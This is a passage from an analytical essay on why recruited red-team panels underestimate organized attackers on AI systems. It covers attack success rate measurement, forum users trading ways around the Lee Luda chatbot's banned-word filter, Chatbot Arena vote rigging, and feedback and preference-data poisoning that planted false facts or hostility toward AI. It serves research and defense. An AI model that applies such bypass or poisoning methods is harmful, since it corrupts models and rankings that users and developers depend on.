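Testers may also share a blind spot. Suppose the panel's background and instructions are equally likely to prevent everyone from finding one of the insights or to double each person's chance of finding it. The average chance is still 5 percent, and the figure for isolated testers barely changes. But the pooled group's chance falls from 99.99 percent to about 50 percent, because testers can't share an idea that none of them had. A company that puts 200 similar employees in one chat channel may therefore gain much less than the table suggests.

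### The best attacker and the average tester

Opinion pollsters want a representative sample because they are estimating an average. A company that wants to know how often ordinary customers will get a rude or mistaken answer should likewise recruit testers who resemble its customers. The damage from a bypass, however, depends on whether the most successful attacker or group finds one, and then on how many people reuse it.

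In the pooling example, the average member contributes 0.15 insights whether or not the group shares them, so the two groups would look equal in a study of average performance. But among 200 isolated testers, the expected number who end up with a working bypass is 0.025. If the testers pool their insights, the expected number is almost exactly 200, about 8,000 times as many. Part of that increase comes from combining insights into a bypass, and the rest comes from members copying it.

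Uneven skill makes a representative panel even less informative. Suppose people still find the weakness once in 10,000 hours on average, but only one person in 1,000 can find it, with a 10 percent chance in each hour of trying. If a company recruits 100 people at random for ten hours each, its chance of finding the weakness is 6.3 percent, down from 9.5 percent when everyone was equally able. If 10,000 members of the public also try for ten hours each, the chance that at least one of them finds it is still 99.9 percent.

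With skill this uneven, longer sessions would help the company very little. If the same 100 people worked for 100 hours each, their chance of success would be only 9.5 percent, because nine times in ten the panel would contain nobody who can do it. The same 10,000 hours from equally able testers would give a 63 percent chance, and ten hours from one suitably skilled person would give 65 percent. Once the system is public, skilled attackers turn up uninvited and tend to stay if they are making progress, so the difference between the panel and the public is probably larger than random recruitment implies.

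Kaur reaches a similar conclusion by asking how much one failed attack should reassure a developer. If a campaign breaks weak systems 90 percent of the time and acceptable ones 10 percent of the time, its failure lowers the odds that the system is weak by a factor of nine. A fixed test set would need roughly 4,400 prompts to provide the same reassurance when distinguishing a failure rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000. These values are illustrative, and failure would be much less informative for an attack that breaks nearly everything, including acceptable systems. Developers can partly check these rates by first running the attackers against a system they know to be weak, but Kaur notes that they almost never publish the result.

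### When sharing slows a group down

In the pooling example, members learn what others know and keep searching as widely as before. In practice, people who see a promising result often drop what they were doing and copy it. Researchers who study collective search have argued for almost two decades about whether this copying does more harm than good.

Much of their work uses simulated searchers on a "rugged landscape," a map of possible solutions with many peaks of different heights. Searchers can see only nearby points, so they may climb a low peak and get stuck. In 2007, David Lazer and Allan Friedman modeled searchers who copied their most successful contacts. *Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) reports that the better the network spread information, the worse the group did in the long run. The searchers all rushed to the first decent peak and stopped looking for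 higher ones.

Human groups have not consistently behaved this way. Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, ran 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 people worked on a complex problem. Groups that shared information did better on average than people searching independently, because good solutions spread. Networks that spread information quickly also did better than slower ones, even on a type of problem expected to favor the slower ones.

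Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, got the opposite result from 180 people trained in statistics. They ran eight trials, each with two groups working on the same prediction problem. Members of the well-connected group could see the best four solutions from anyone in the group, while members of the poorly connected group saw only the solutions of four neighbors. After the first round, the average solution in the well-connected groups was 69 percent better. By the fifteenth and last round, the poorly connected group had the best solution in all eight trials. In four of them it had found the best solution possible, which no well-connected group ever did. Both kinds of group explored equally often, but the poorly connected groups tried a wider range of solutions.

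The rules of that experiment may explain some of the disagreement. Participants could copy a whole solution or change one variable of their own, and the software reversed any change that made things worse. They could not explain an idea or combine halves of two solutions. The disagreement may also depend on how people choose what to copy. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) simulated 100 searchers and reproduced both results. Slow networks did better when searchers copied their best-performing contact, and fast networks did better when searchers copied the most common solution among a few contacts.

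Akçakır and colleagues simulated searchers who could either copy a neighbor's solution or use the neighbor's skills to look for improvements to their own. On complex problems, groups of 16 that only copied found a worse best solution than 16 searchers working alone. Groups that borrowed skills found a better best solution than the lone searchers, and did best when all members were connected to each other. Their average member did worse, however, because nobody adopted the best solution. Akçakır and colleagues suggest borrowing skills first and copying later. This would also suit attackers, because only one member needs to succeed before the rest can reuse the result.

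Pooling insights is much closer to borrowing skills than to copying solutions, so this model favors sharing in the three-part example. In that example, a group of 200 that shares would do worse than 200 isolated searchers only if convergence left it with no more variety than six independent searchers. A one-part weakness leaves no such margin, and any narrowing of the search reduces the group's chance of finding it.

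What people share matters too. Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015), in *Facts and Figuring*, found that tightly clustered networks of 16 people gathered more varied information but came up with less varied theories about it. Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008), in *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, had people guess numbers for points and found that group members tended to settle on similar answers even when a different one was just as good. This tendency would help a developer, because a group of attackers that has settled on one approach loses a lot when the developer closes it. It's also a reason to keep some testers apart when the aim is to collect many different weaknesses. None of these experiments involved attackers, and most had small stakes and short sessions, so they show that sharing can backfire but not how often it does on a forum that lasts for years.

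### Attack success rates and what they count

Reports on red teams usually summarize their results as an attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a rate estimates the chance of success under a particular threat model, so it isn't a property of the system that holds for any attacker. The threat model specifies what counts as success, which harmful goals the attackers have, and what resources and information they can use. The rate also depends on a counting rule that turns many attempts at one goal into a single success or failure.

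The number of tries allowed per request can by itself determine which attack looks stronger. Huang and colleagues reported that their attack on the open model Llama 2 succeeded on 89 percent of harmful requests, against 31 percent for an established rival. Chouldechova and colleagues noticed that the first figure counted a request as a success if any of 392 tries worked, while the second allowed one try. A request with a 1 percent chance of success per try has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 unaltered requests repeatedly to a small version of Llama 2. The success rate was 83 percent when they counted a success in any of 50 tries. The best of 17 specialized attacks in an earlier comparison had scored 88 percent on the same model with about as many tries, though with a different judge.

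*The Great Pretender* (2026) measures an attack's reliability by counting a request as broken only if every attempt succeeds. An attack that works half the time would score 50 percent on one try, 99.9 percent if any of ten tries is enough, and 0.1 percent if all ten must work. The any-try rule suits an attacker who needs one harmful answer and can keep asking, while the all-tries rule is closer to what a forum member wants to know before relying on somebody else's jailbreak.

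A success rate for one try can't be converted directly into a rate for many, because some requests are much easier to get answered than others. Suppose one attack always works on 30 percent of requests and never on the rest, while another works 5 percent of the time on every request. On a single try, the first succeeds six times as often. After 15 tries, it is still at 30 percent, while the second has reached 54 percent. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) observed a similar reversal by the fifteenth try between two real attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. They derived an approximate formula for the success rate after N tries, 1 − C/Nᵃ, where C and a depend on how the chances vary between requests. When a is small, many requests almost never succeed, so the success rate rises slowly with more tries.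 They use the formula to forecast the results of large attacks from small tests, but it applies only to the mix of requests and the attack method used to estimate it.

Errors in judging answers distort the rate further. If a judge recognizes a share t of successful attacks and wrongly counts a share f of failed ones as successes, a system with a true attack success rate of s will have a measured rate that averages t × s + f × (1 − s). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems each succeed half the time, and the judge is 80 percent accurate on both. The measured rates are 60 and 46 percent because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system. Under the any-try rule, if a judge wrongly flags 2 percent of safe answers, independently each time, a perfectly safe system will appear to fail on almost every request that gets 392 tries.

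The requests may not be harmful either. The earlier comparison of 17 attacks included ten requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, but Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering only one of them would clearly do so. It would also be a mistake to compare the 35 percent success rate of Anthropic's crowdworkers with the Korean participants' 52 successes in 82 attempts. Both groups rated their own attacks, but they had different aims, attacked different systems and had different ideas of success.

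Even the any-try rule doesn't fully account for organized adversaries, because it treats attempts as independent. It covers an attacker who asks the same thing a thousand times, but not a group in which one person's partial success changes what the next person tries. A rate for that threat would have to count how many groups, rather than attempts, succeed in a given time. Kaur's argument about expert campaigns implies the same, and such evidence takes a lot of work to gather. If five independent groups each spent months attacking a system and all five failed, the exact calculation behind the rule of three would still allow a success rate of up to 45 percent for the next group.

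## Brigading: volunteers acting on one target

In brigading, many people from one community act on the same outside target at about the same time. They don't need to discover anything, because each does something anyone could do alone, such as leaving a comment, casting a vote or sending a chatbot a rude message. The damage comes from their numbers and timing, so isolated testers could try every action the group will later use and still not show a developer what brigading would do.

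### The course of a raid

Mariconti, Suarez-Tangil and colleagues (2018), in *You Know What to Do*, describe a typical raid on a YouTube video. Somebody posts a link to the video on another site, such as 4chan's /pol/ board, perhaps adding "you know what to do." People with no previous connection to the video soon post hateful comments on it, then return to the thread to boast. Raiders also use these threads to post screenshots of the target's reaction and to share accounts that others can borrow, as Hine, Onaolapo and colleagues (2016) reported in *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump*.

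The call to action may be vague partly because moderators can ban people who openly call for raids on /pol/. The vague call still works because regulars have seen earlier raids and know what to do. Recruited strangers who got the same link and five-word message would not know what the organizers wanted.

The group uses reports from the target to decide whether to continue, change its approach or stop. Hine and colleagues followed one short-lived campaign. In September 2016, after Google announced machine-learning software to combat trolling, readers of a /pol/ thread were urged to confuse such software by using code words on Twitter and elsewhere. On /pol/ itself, use of one code word rose to more than five times its normal rate that day, and use of another nearly doubled. Four days later the burst was over, although some people kept using the words.

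The campaign hardly registered outside the forum. In a 1 percent sample of public tweets, its most popular hashtag appeared in five of three million tweets on the busiest day, which suggests about 500 tweets across all of Twitter. The campaign may have stayed small because the raiders could not see whether they had affected the software, so they had no successes to post. A chatbot answers within seconds, which gives raiders much more encouragement.

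### Measuring raids on YouTube and Reddit

To look for raids on a larger scale, Hine and colleagues compared 10,809 /pol/ threads from the summer of 2016 with the comments on 19,568 YouTube videos linked in those threads. For 14 percent of the videos, commenting peaked between the posting of the link and the last post in the thread. That window was one-twentieth of the period they searched, so it would have contained about 5 percent of the peaks if they were spread evenly. But people often link to videos that are new or in the news, which attract comments anyway.

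The timing of individual comments is better evidence. Hine and colleagues shifted each thread's timeline along the timeline of the video's comments to find the best match. When the two matched with almost no delay, the video tended to receive more hateful comments and to share more of its commenters with at least one other linked video. This overlap suggests that some accounts took part in repeated raids, but the researchers didn't claim they could tell whether any particular video had been raided.

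In *Community Interaction and Conflict on the Web*, Kumar, Hamilton and colleagues (2018) studied 40 months of activity in 36,000 discussion boards, or communities, on Reddit. They found 137,113 posts in which one community linked to a discussion in another. To allow for visitors who would have come anyway, they compared each linked discussion with a similar one from the same community that had no such link. After the link appeared, comments from members of the linking community rose by a factor of 8.8 in the linked discussions and 1.6 in the others.

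Kumar and colleagues counted a link as a mobilization if these comments rose by more than that factor of 1.6. They found 22,075 mobilizations, and a text classifier labeled 1,809 of them as starting with a post hostile to the target. Fewer than 1 percent of communities started 74 percent of the hostile mobilizations, and fewer than 0.1 percent started 38 percent.

Some of this concentration is inevitable, because 1,809 events can have come from at most 5 percent of 36,000 communities. But if 1 percent means 360 communities, they started an average of nearly four hostile mobilizations each, and the top 36 started about 19 each. The total is also uncertain, because the classifier agreed with human judges only 80 percent of the time and labeled just 8 percent of links as hostile.

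The people who start these conflicts differ from those who join in. Users who posted the hostile links were about 10 percent more active in their own community than comparable members. The members who followed the links and commented were less involved in that community, where they had made only 17 percent of their earlier comments, compared with 30 percent for comparable members who stayed away. A company that recruited a forum's best-known regulars as testers would therefore get people who could start a raid, but few who would carry it out.

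A raid can also have effects that last beyond the day it happens, which a short test would miss. In the month afterwards, the attackers commented more in the target community than before and the defenders commented less. Defenders who argued back, often angrily, stayed more active, although this correlation doesn't prove that arguing helped.

Mariconti and colleagues tried to predict raids. They took 428 videos marked as raided in Hine's measurements, 789 that /pol/ had linked to without raiding, and 14,444 others from YouTube. Their system used each video's title, tags, description, audio transcript and preview image. Given one raided video and one other at random, it would rank the raided one as more at risk 94 percent of the time.

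The system would be less useful in practice than that suggests. The test set contained 85 raided videos among 14,975. One version of the system caught 88 percent of them, but only by flagging roughly 16 percent of all the videos, and only about 3 in 100 flagged videos had been raided. The proportion would be lower still on YouTube as a whole, where raids are much rarer. The researchers had also left out borderline cases, which made the task easier. When they considered only videos linked from /pol/, the 94 percent fell to 80 percent.

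Nearly all of the system's predictive power came from the written information about the videos. Words such as "police" and "lives," the latter probably from Black Lives Matter, distinguished the raided videos. A developer might likewise be able to guess which features of a product will attract hostility, but would struggle to predict whether or when a raid will come.

### Lee Luda

The Korean start-up Scatter Lab tested its chatbot Lee Luda for far longer than a typical red-teaming exercise. *Lee Lu-da 2.0* (Chea, 2021), an interview with the company's chief executive, Kim Jong-youn, reports that about 2,000 people talked to the bot over some six months. Staff picked out biased and violent words from those conversations and blocked Luda from using them. The company launched Luda on Facebook Messenger in December 2020, with the persona of a 20-year-old female student, and suspended it about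 three weeks later. By then 820,000 people had talked to it, about 400 times as many as in the trial.

Kim admitted that the list of banned words had been insufficient. By the rule of three, if none of 2,000 testers raised an offensive topic, as many as 0.15 percent of similar users, or 1,230 out of 820,000, might still raise it. But many of Luda's users were unlike the testers and learned from one another.

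After the launch, people on several Korean message boards posted advice on turning Luda (also spelled Iruda) into a "sex slave," with screenshots of their conversations, according to The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot ‘Luda’ will socialize in time* (2021). Choi's *'Female College Student AI' Iruda Faces Homophobia Controversy* reports that others asked how far the bot would go and traded ways around the banned-word list. A list compiled from what each tester happened to say is a weak defense against such people, because one user who finds a gap can tell all the others.

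Scatter Lab had expected abuse in general. On January 8, Kim wrote that the company's experience made it obvious that people would treat the bot in socially unacceptable ways, and that no keyword filter could stop them all. He planned to use the hostile conversations as training material. But his later description of the trial doesn't mention anyone whose task was to attack Luda, so the company apparently built its main filter from the conversations of people who had not been asked to act like abusers.

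The message boards were not simply staging grounds for a raid. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing How Users Display Self-Disclosure and Authenticity in Conversation with Human-Like Agents*, examined 639 screenshots that users posted on a board devoted to Luda in the first eight days of January 2021. They compared what each person said to the bot with the title that person gave the post:

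| Attitude to Luda | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| Sincere and friendly | 8% |
| Sincere and hostile | 13% |
| Friendly to the bot, mocking in the title | 16% |
| Surprised by the bot | 10% |
| Unclear | 54% |

Some posters on the board were moved by Luda's kindness, while others tried to humiliate it for an audience. That mixture is plausible for a fan community, although the three researchers who labeled the posts often disagreed about the mocking ones, and users chose which conversations to show. A developer who banned everyone on the board would have lost some of Luda's most devoted users along with its abusers.

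Accounts differ on whether users changed Luda itself. A news report in the AI Incident Database describes groups "training" the bot to produce hate speech through its personalization feature. Kim denied that Luda had failed as Microsoft's Tay did, saying that Luda did not immediately learn from its conversations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* summarizes the Korean privacy regulator's findings, which make Kim's account more plausible. Luda selected its replies from a database of 100 million messages that women in their twenties had written on the messaging service KakaoTalk. Users may therefore have steered their own conversations without changing what Luda said to everyone else.

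Several of Luda's worst problems had nothing to do with attackers. When a user asked why it was sensitive about lesbians, Luda replied that it hated them. It also called the subway seats reserved for pregnant women disgusting, according to Buaeri's *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended*. Ordinary users could easily have raised either subject. Scatter Lab said it had filtered discriminatory expressions when it found them during the trial, but asking about minorities more systematically would probably have exposed more.

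The regulator objected to how Scatter Lab handled data. The company had trained Luda on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users of its other apps without valid consent. It had also published a model online along with 1,431 messages, some of which contained names and locations. The regulator imposed penalties of 103.3 million won, or about $93,000. In June 2025 a Seoul court ordered the company to pay the plaintiffs up to 400,000 won each. Hogan Lovells' *South Korea* lists the decision as under appeal. Red teamers attacking the bot would have had little chance of discovering how the company obtained its data.

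Before relaunching Luda in 2022, Scatter Lab tested the new version for about three weeks. Asia Economy reported that 99.56 percent of a random sample of its answers were safe, above the target of 99 percent. About one answer in 227 was still unsafe, and a random sample reveals little about what message board users working together could get the bot to say.

### Systems that count or learn from users

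A hateful comment mostly affects the people who read it, but a vote or rating can affect everyone if the system adds it to a total or uses it in training. Hine and colleagues mention attempts by /pol/ users to skew online polls after the 2016 US presidential debates. Leaderboards that rank AI models by popular vote could be skewed in the same way.

On Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings. A model rated d points above another has an expected share of wins against it of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), which is 50 percent when the ratings are equal and about 64 percent when the lead is 100 points.

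*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested how many false votes it would take to raise a model's rank, using a record of about 1.7 million real votes. The site had more than 190 models, so a given model appeared in only about 1 percent of comparisons, and an attacker who waited for it would go through about 100 comparisons to cast one useful vote. But votes on other pairs can also change the target's rank, because the ratings depend on one another. By rigging those votes too, Min and colleagues improved rankings with only hundreds of false votes.

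A rough calculation shows why so few votes can matter. If a model has won 55 percent of 17,000 comparisons (one percent of 1.7 million), 300 extra wins raise its share to 55.8 percent. Against an average opponent, that adds about five and a half rating points, enough to overtake any rival with a smaller lead. Leads near the top can be very small. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing a carefully chosen 0.003 percent of votes could change which models ranked highest.

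One person making one comparison a minute would need about 500 hours to cast 300 useful votes, because they would have to wait for the target to appear. If 300 volunteers shared the work, each would finish in under two hours.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that anonymity is a weak protection because attackers can often tell which model wrote an answer. It also simulated how many votes an attacker would need to manipulate the rankings. It proposed requiring users to log in, limiting how often they can vote, and looking for suspicious votes. The first two measures make manipulation harder for one person who runs many accounts. They do much less against a brigade of real people who each have an account and vote a few times. Detection might catch the brigade because its members make similar choices, but sincere fans of a model also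 vote alike.

Both studies used past votes or simulated attackers, so they show that a raid could succeed but not that one has succeeded. A company with a model to promote may also have a stronger motive than any group of volunteers.

Feedback buttons create a similar weakness. Some developers record which answers users like and train the model to give more like them. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, showed that a single user could use only ordinary prompts, upvotes and downvotes to change such a model for everyone. They got models to adopt invented facts and false financial news, and to write less secure code.

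Other evidence suggests broader changes are harder. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes an attempt to make two models express hostility toward AI whenever a certain subject came up. The attackers controlled 10 percent of the pairs of preferred and rejected answers used in training. Both models learned to favor the planted answer in nearly all of those pairs, but on new prompts the attack succeeded only 30 percent of the time with one model and 7 percent with the other. The two studies had different goals and training methods, so their results don't show exactly how much harder it is to change a general attitude than to plant a single claim.

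Ten percent of the ratings is a large share for volunteers to supply if every user gives feedback. But if only 1 percent of a million users rate an answer, about 1,100 raiders who each rate one would supply a tenth of the ratings. Before release, nearly all ratings come from people the developer recruited, who have no reason to lie. A model can therefore improve steadily on their feedback and still be easy to corrupt once anyone can rate its answers.

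### Telling a raid from spontaneous anger

A sudden wave of hostility doesn't prove that anyone organized it. Mariconti and colleagues admit that raids are hard to define precisely. A controversial video can attract hundreds of angry viewers who have never heard of /pol/, and a news story can anger people on a forum and in a comment section at the same time. Shared accounts and a link posted just before the surge make coordination more likely, but the link may only have told people about something that would have angered them anyway.

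Kumar's measure has this problem too. It counted a mobilization when comments from one community rose faster than expected, so one or two extra visitors could be enough in a quiet discussion. Kumar and colleagues also warn that the people they call attackers weren't all hostile. *Extracting Inter-community Conflicts in Reddit* (2018) found that 77.2 percent of conflicts between Reddit communities ran in both directions. Large communities were involved in more conflicts, but most of these were minor and did not imply that the whole community was misbehaving.

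A company with an embarrassing product has a reason to call what happened an "attack", because the word moves blame from the product to its users and makes the failure seem exceptional. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack for Tay, and Kim spoke of hostile attacks on Luda. But Choi quotes Lee Jae-woong, the founder of the Korean internet company Daum, as saying that the bigger problem lay with the company behind Luda, which should have filtered out discrimination and hatred from the start.

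Both explanations can be partly right, and each requires different tests. If one curious user could have produced the same reply without advice, the company needs more ordinary testers or better questions, but if the reply depended on instructions from a forum, the company needs testers who share what they find. Scatter Lab could have estimated how many of Luda's offensive replies belonged to each group by checking whether users had sent similar messages before the advice appeared on the message boards. Outsiders couldn't do this because they had only the screenshots that users chose to post, and Kim said some of those were manipulated.

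## Review fraud: paid coordination and misleading imitations

Review fraud is the buying, selling or coordinated posting of false product or business reviews. Unlike a raid, it can continue for as long as it is profitable. Researchers have tried the same detection method on fake reviews they commissioned from strangers working alone and on suspected fakes from a real review site, and the comparison shows how misleading an imitation of an organized adversary can be.

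### How a seller buys a review

For *The Fault in the Stars*, Oak and Shafiq (2021) infiltrated the trade in Amazon reviews by posing as customers in Facebook groups. They obtained lists of about 1,600 products from agents and surveyed 38 agents and 36 reviewers.

A seller first tells an agent, or broker, which products need five-star reviews. The agent advertises them in recruiting groups on Facebook and other platforms. A customer who wants one of the products buys it on Amazon with their own money and sends the agent a screenshot of the order, which the seller confirms. After the product arrives, the customer posts a five-star review and sends a second screenshot when the review appears. The seller then refunds the full price, usually through PayPal, and pays the agent a commission.

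The agents in the survey lived in Pakistan and Bangladesh and earned an average of $4.42 per review. They worked in teams of 10 to 200, each under an administrator who dealt with the sellers, and had training materials, leader boards and bonuses for the top performers. The reviewers lived in the United States, Britain and Canada, and all had at least a bachelor's degree. Oak and Shafiq approached the most active members of one large group, so casual participants may differ. But these teams divided their labor far more completely than the crowd around Tay did.

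The fullest measurements of the trade come from He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*. A 2021 version reports that about 23 Facebook groups were active on an average day between March and October 2020. Each had around 16,000 members and 568 new requests for reviews a day, or about 13,000 daily requests in total. Some sellers and reviewers belonged to several groups, so the totals include double counting. Facebook deleted groups from time to time, but they quickly reappeared. FOX6's *Massive database of fake Amazon reviews exposed* describes a leak involving a server with more than 13 million records, including messages between Amazon vendors and reviewers, that potentially implicated over 200,000 people.

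### What the reviews did for sellers

From October 2019 to June 2020, research assistants working for He and colleagues picked posts from the groups roughly at random and traced them to about 1,500 products on Amazon. The researchers then tracked each product's reviews, ratings, price and sales rank. The products already had an average rating of 4.4 stars, and only 94 were in their first month on the site.

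When sellers began recruiting reviewers, the average rating of new reviews rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars at its peak, and the number of reviews per week nearly doubled. Estimated sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20. The gain in ratings began to fade after two weeks, while the gain in sales lasted at least several weeks. After the sellers' last recruiting post, sales fell and one-star reviews became more common. Within eight weeks, the average rating of new reviews fell from 4.4 to 4.1 stars, according to He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio's *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, an overview of the same research. They concluded that the sellers who bought fake reviews mostly sold low-quality products and that customers felt deceived.

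Many sellers also cut prices and bought advertising during these campaigns, so the fake reviews may not have caused all of the increase in sales. To isolate their effect, He and colleagues used a purge in March 2020, when Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual. Sellers who had recruited just before or during the purge got little benefit from their fake reviews. The researchers treated these sellers' products as a control group and subtracted the change in their sales from the change for products whose sellers had recruited at other times. They estimated that fake reviews improved a product's sales rank by about 16 percent. They assumed that Amazon had not targeted particular kinds of product in the purge, and their checks supported this.

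A fake review costs the seller the product plus fees and taxes. Let λ be the seller's profit margin before Amazon's commission, as a share of the price. Assuming average US sales tax, PayPal's fee and an 8 percent commission to Amazon, He and colleagues calculated that one fake review pays for itself if it brings in (1.175 − λ)/(λ − 0.08) additional genuine sales. A $25 product that costs $15 to make has a margin of 0.4 and needs 2.4 such sales. If it costs $20 to make, it needs 8.1. The trade therefore works best for products that cost little to make relative to their price. Purchases by misled customers also fund the next round of fake reviews, whereas a red team stops when its budget runs out.

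Amazon eventually deleted about 43 percent of the reviews posted for the products that He and colleagues followed, but it took over 100 days on average. Half of the recruiting campaigns lasted six days or less, so a seller could often finish one long before Amazon reacted. Oak and Shafiq watched their 1,600 products for six weeks. Amazon removed 20 from sale, and nearly half of the 1,600 lost no reviews. In 32 cases, the seller lost reviews and then recruited replacements, and in another 29 cases, deletions and new campaigns kept alternating. A trial that ended at the first deletion would have counted many of these cases as successes for Amazon.

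### Commissioned fakes and Yelp's fakes

Training a fake-review detector requires examples known to be fake, which are hard to get. For *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (2011), Ott, Choi and colleagues commissioned their own on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the marketplace where Anthropic later hired most of its red teamers. They paid 400 workers a dollar each to write one favorable review of one of 20 popular Chicago hotels. Workers were told to imagine that they worked in the hotel's marketing department and that their boss wanted a fake customer review, and they had up to 30 minutes to write it. The researchers compared these reviews with 400 five-star TripAdvisor reviews of the same hotels, leaving out first-time reviewers because their reviews were more likely to be fraudulent.

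Three students who read 160 of these reviews classified 53 to 62 percent of them correctly, where guessing would have given 50 percent. Ott and colleagues then trained a program on the words and pairs of words in each review, along with psychological categories of words. It classified 89.8 percent correctly, including reviews of hotels that were not in its training data.

Two years later, Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues (2013), in *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*, tried the approach on a commercial site. Yelp automatically filters reviews it considers suspicious, but left them publicly visible. The researchers collected about 64,000 reviews of Chicago hotels and restaurants, of which Yelp had filtered 14 percent. They trained and tested a program on equal numbers of filtered and unfiltered reviews. Using words and pairs of words, it classified 67.8 percent of the restaurant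 reviews correctly and did slightly worse on hotels.

To check whether their own methods had caused the difference, Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the original experiment and got 88.8 percent on the commissioned reviews. They also selected favorable Yelp reviews of popular hotels to match the commissioned set more closely. Finally, they trained the program on commissioned fakes and tested it on Yelp's.

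| Fake reviews used in training | Fake reviews used in testing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioned | Commissioned | 88.8% |
| Filtered by Yelp | Filtered by Yelp | 67.6% |
| Commissioned | Filtered by Yelp | 53–55% |

The last row most resembles a company testing a safeguard on recruited people and then releasing it. The company would have seen the program miss about one fake in ten in its tests, but the program missed about two in three on Yelp.

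Training on Yelp's own data helped, but not enough for practical use. In the 67.8 percent result for restaurants, the program caught 79 percent of the filtered reviews but also flagged 44 percent of the unfiltered ones. At the same error rates on the full collection, where one review in seven was filtered, about three in four of the reviews it flagged would be ones Yelp had accepted.

### Why the two sets of fakes differed

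Mukherjee and colleagues looked for an explanation in the reviews' wording. They calculated how often each word w appeared in fake reviews, F(w), and in genuine ones, N(w), and compared both with their average, M(w). The Jensen–Shannon divergence, ½ Σ F(w) log₂(F(w)/M(w)) + ½ Σ N(w) log₂(N(w)/M(w)), adds up the differences over all words. It is 0 if fake and genuine reviews use every word equally often, and 1 if they have no words in common. The divergence was 0.27 for the commissioned reviews, 0.12 for Yelp's hotel reviews and 0.10 for its restaurant reviews.

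The filtered reviews on Yelp used most words about as often as the unfiltered ones and overused only a few, such as "nice," "deal" and "comfort." The researchers suggested that the crowdworkers knew little about the hotels and had no reason to try hard, while people who promote a business on Yelp know it well and care about the result. They didn't ask anyone who wrote the reviews, so this is a guess. It would fit the Amazon trade, though, where reviewers have the product and get no refund until the review appears. The median price of those products was $24, so a reviewer had far more at stake than a worker who earned a dollar whether or not the review was convincing.

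The commissioned reviewers also had no history, because Ott and colleagues accepted only one review per worker to ensure that every review had a different author. On Yelp, Mukherjee and colleagues could examine each reviewer's other posts. They measured the most reviews posted in one day, the share that were favorable, their average length, how far their ratings were from other people's, and how similar the reviews were to one another. Three quarters of the people who wrote filtered reviews had posted at least six reviews in a day, while 90 percent of other reviewers had never posted more than three. These five measures gave an accuracy of 83 percent, and adding pairs of words raised it to 85 percent for hotels and 86 percent for restaurants. Nobody could have discovered this from the 400 commissioned reviews, because a worker who writes one review has no pattern of behavior to measure.

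### The objection to using Yelp's filter

All of these figures are based on labels from Yelp's filter, with filtered reviews counted as fake and the rest as genuine. Yelp admits that the filter catches some honest reviews, and it presumably misses some fakes. The detector may therefore have been more accurate than the figures suggest, because some of its apparent errors may have been wrong labels.

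Random mistakes in the labels can't explain the results. If a share e of the labels in each group were wrong at random, a detector with a true accuracy of 90 percent would have a measured accuracy of 0.9 × (1 − e) + 0.1 × e. That equals 68 percent when e is about 27 percent. But with that many random errors, no detector could agree with the labels more than about 73 percent of the time, and the one that used reviewers' behavior reached 86 percent.

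Systematic mistakes by the filter are harder to dismiss. Mukherjee and colleagues suspected that Yelp's filter relied on reviewers' behavior. If so, a program that measures behavior will predict the filter's decisions well even when those decisions are wrong. The filtered group might then include honest people with unusual habits, who would write much as other customers do. The 86 percent is therefore better evidence of how the filter works than of how to catch fraud, and the fall from 89 to 68 percent may exaggerate how much more convincing real fakes are.

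He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*, avoided relying on a site's filter by studying Amazon products whose sellers they had seen recruiting reviewers. A program that read all of a product's reviews together classified 77 percent of products correctly, but it caught only 56 percent of those that bought reviews. This supports the doubts about detecting fakes by their wording, even though the program had an easier task than judging one review at a time. The researchers didn't test a detector trained on commissioned reviews, so the Yelp experiment is the only direct comparison here of the two kinds of fake.

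### Tracing the group through accounts, timing and payments

Amazon sellers who pay for reviews usually recruit real customers who also make honest purchases, so neither a single review nor the account behind it necessarily looks suspicious. The sellers' weakness is that they all recruit from the same limited pool of people.

Suppose two products each have 100 reviewers, drawn at random from the 6.1 million people who had reviewed products in Amazon's Home & Kitchen category. On average, the products would share 100 × 100/6,100,000 reviewers, or about 0.0016. If each seller recruited 100 reviewers from the same Facebook group of 16,000, the products would share an average of 0.6, nearly 400 times as many. Real shoppers don't choose products at random, so honest products share more reviewers than this calculation suggests, but they should still share far fewer than products whose sellers recruit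 from the same group.

He and colleagues built a network in which two products are connected if they have a reviewer in common. For each product they calculated how many reviewers it shared with others, how central it was in the network, and how often the products connected to it were also connected to one another. They trained a program on 80 percent of the products, a mixture of known buyers of fake reviews and similar competitors, and tested it on the rest:

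| Information used | Accuracy | Buyers caught | Other products correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of shared reviewers | 82.1% | 79.7% | 83.9% |
| Ratings, timing and other metadata | 81.1% | 74.8% | 85.8% |
| Review text | 77.0% | 55.9% | 92.9% |
| Images | 59.9% | 34.3% | 79.2% |
| Everything combined | 86.0% | 83.2% | 88.1% |

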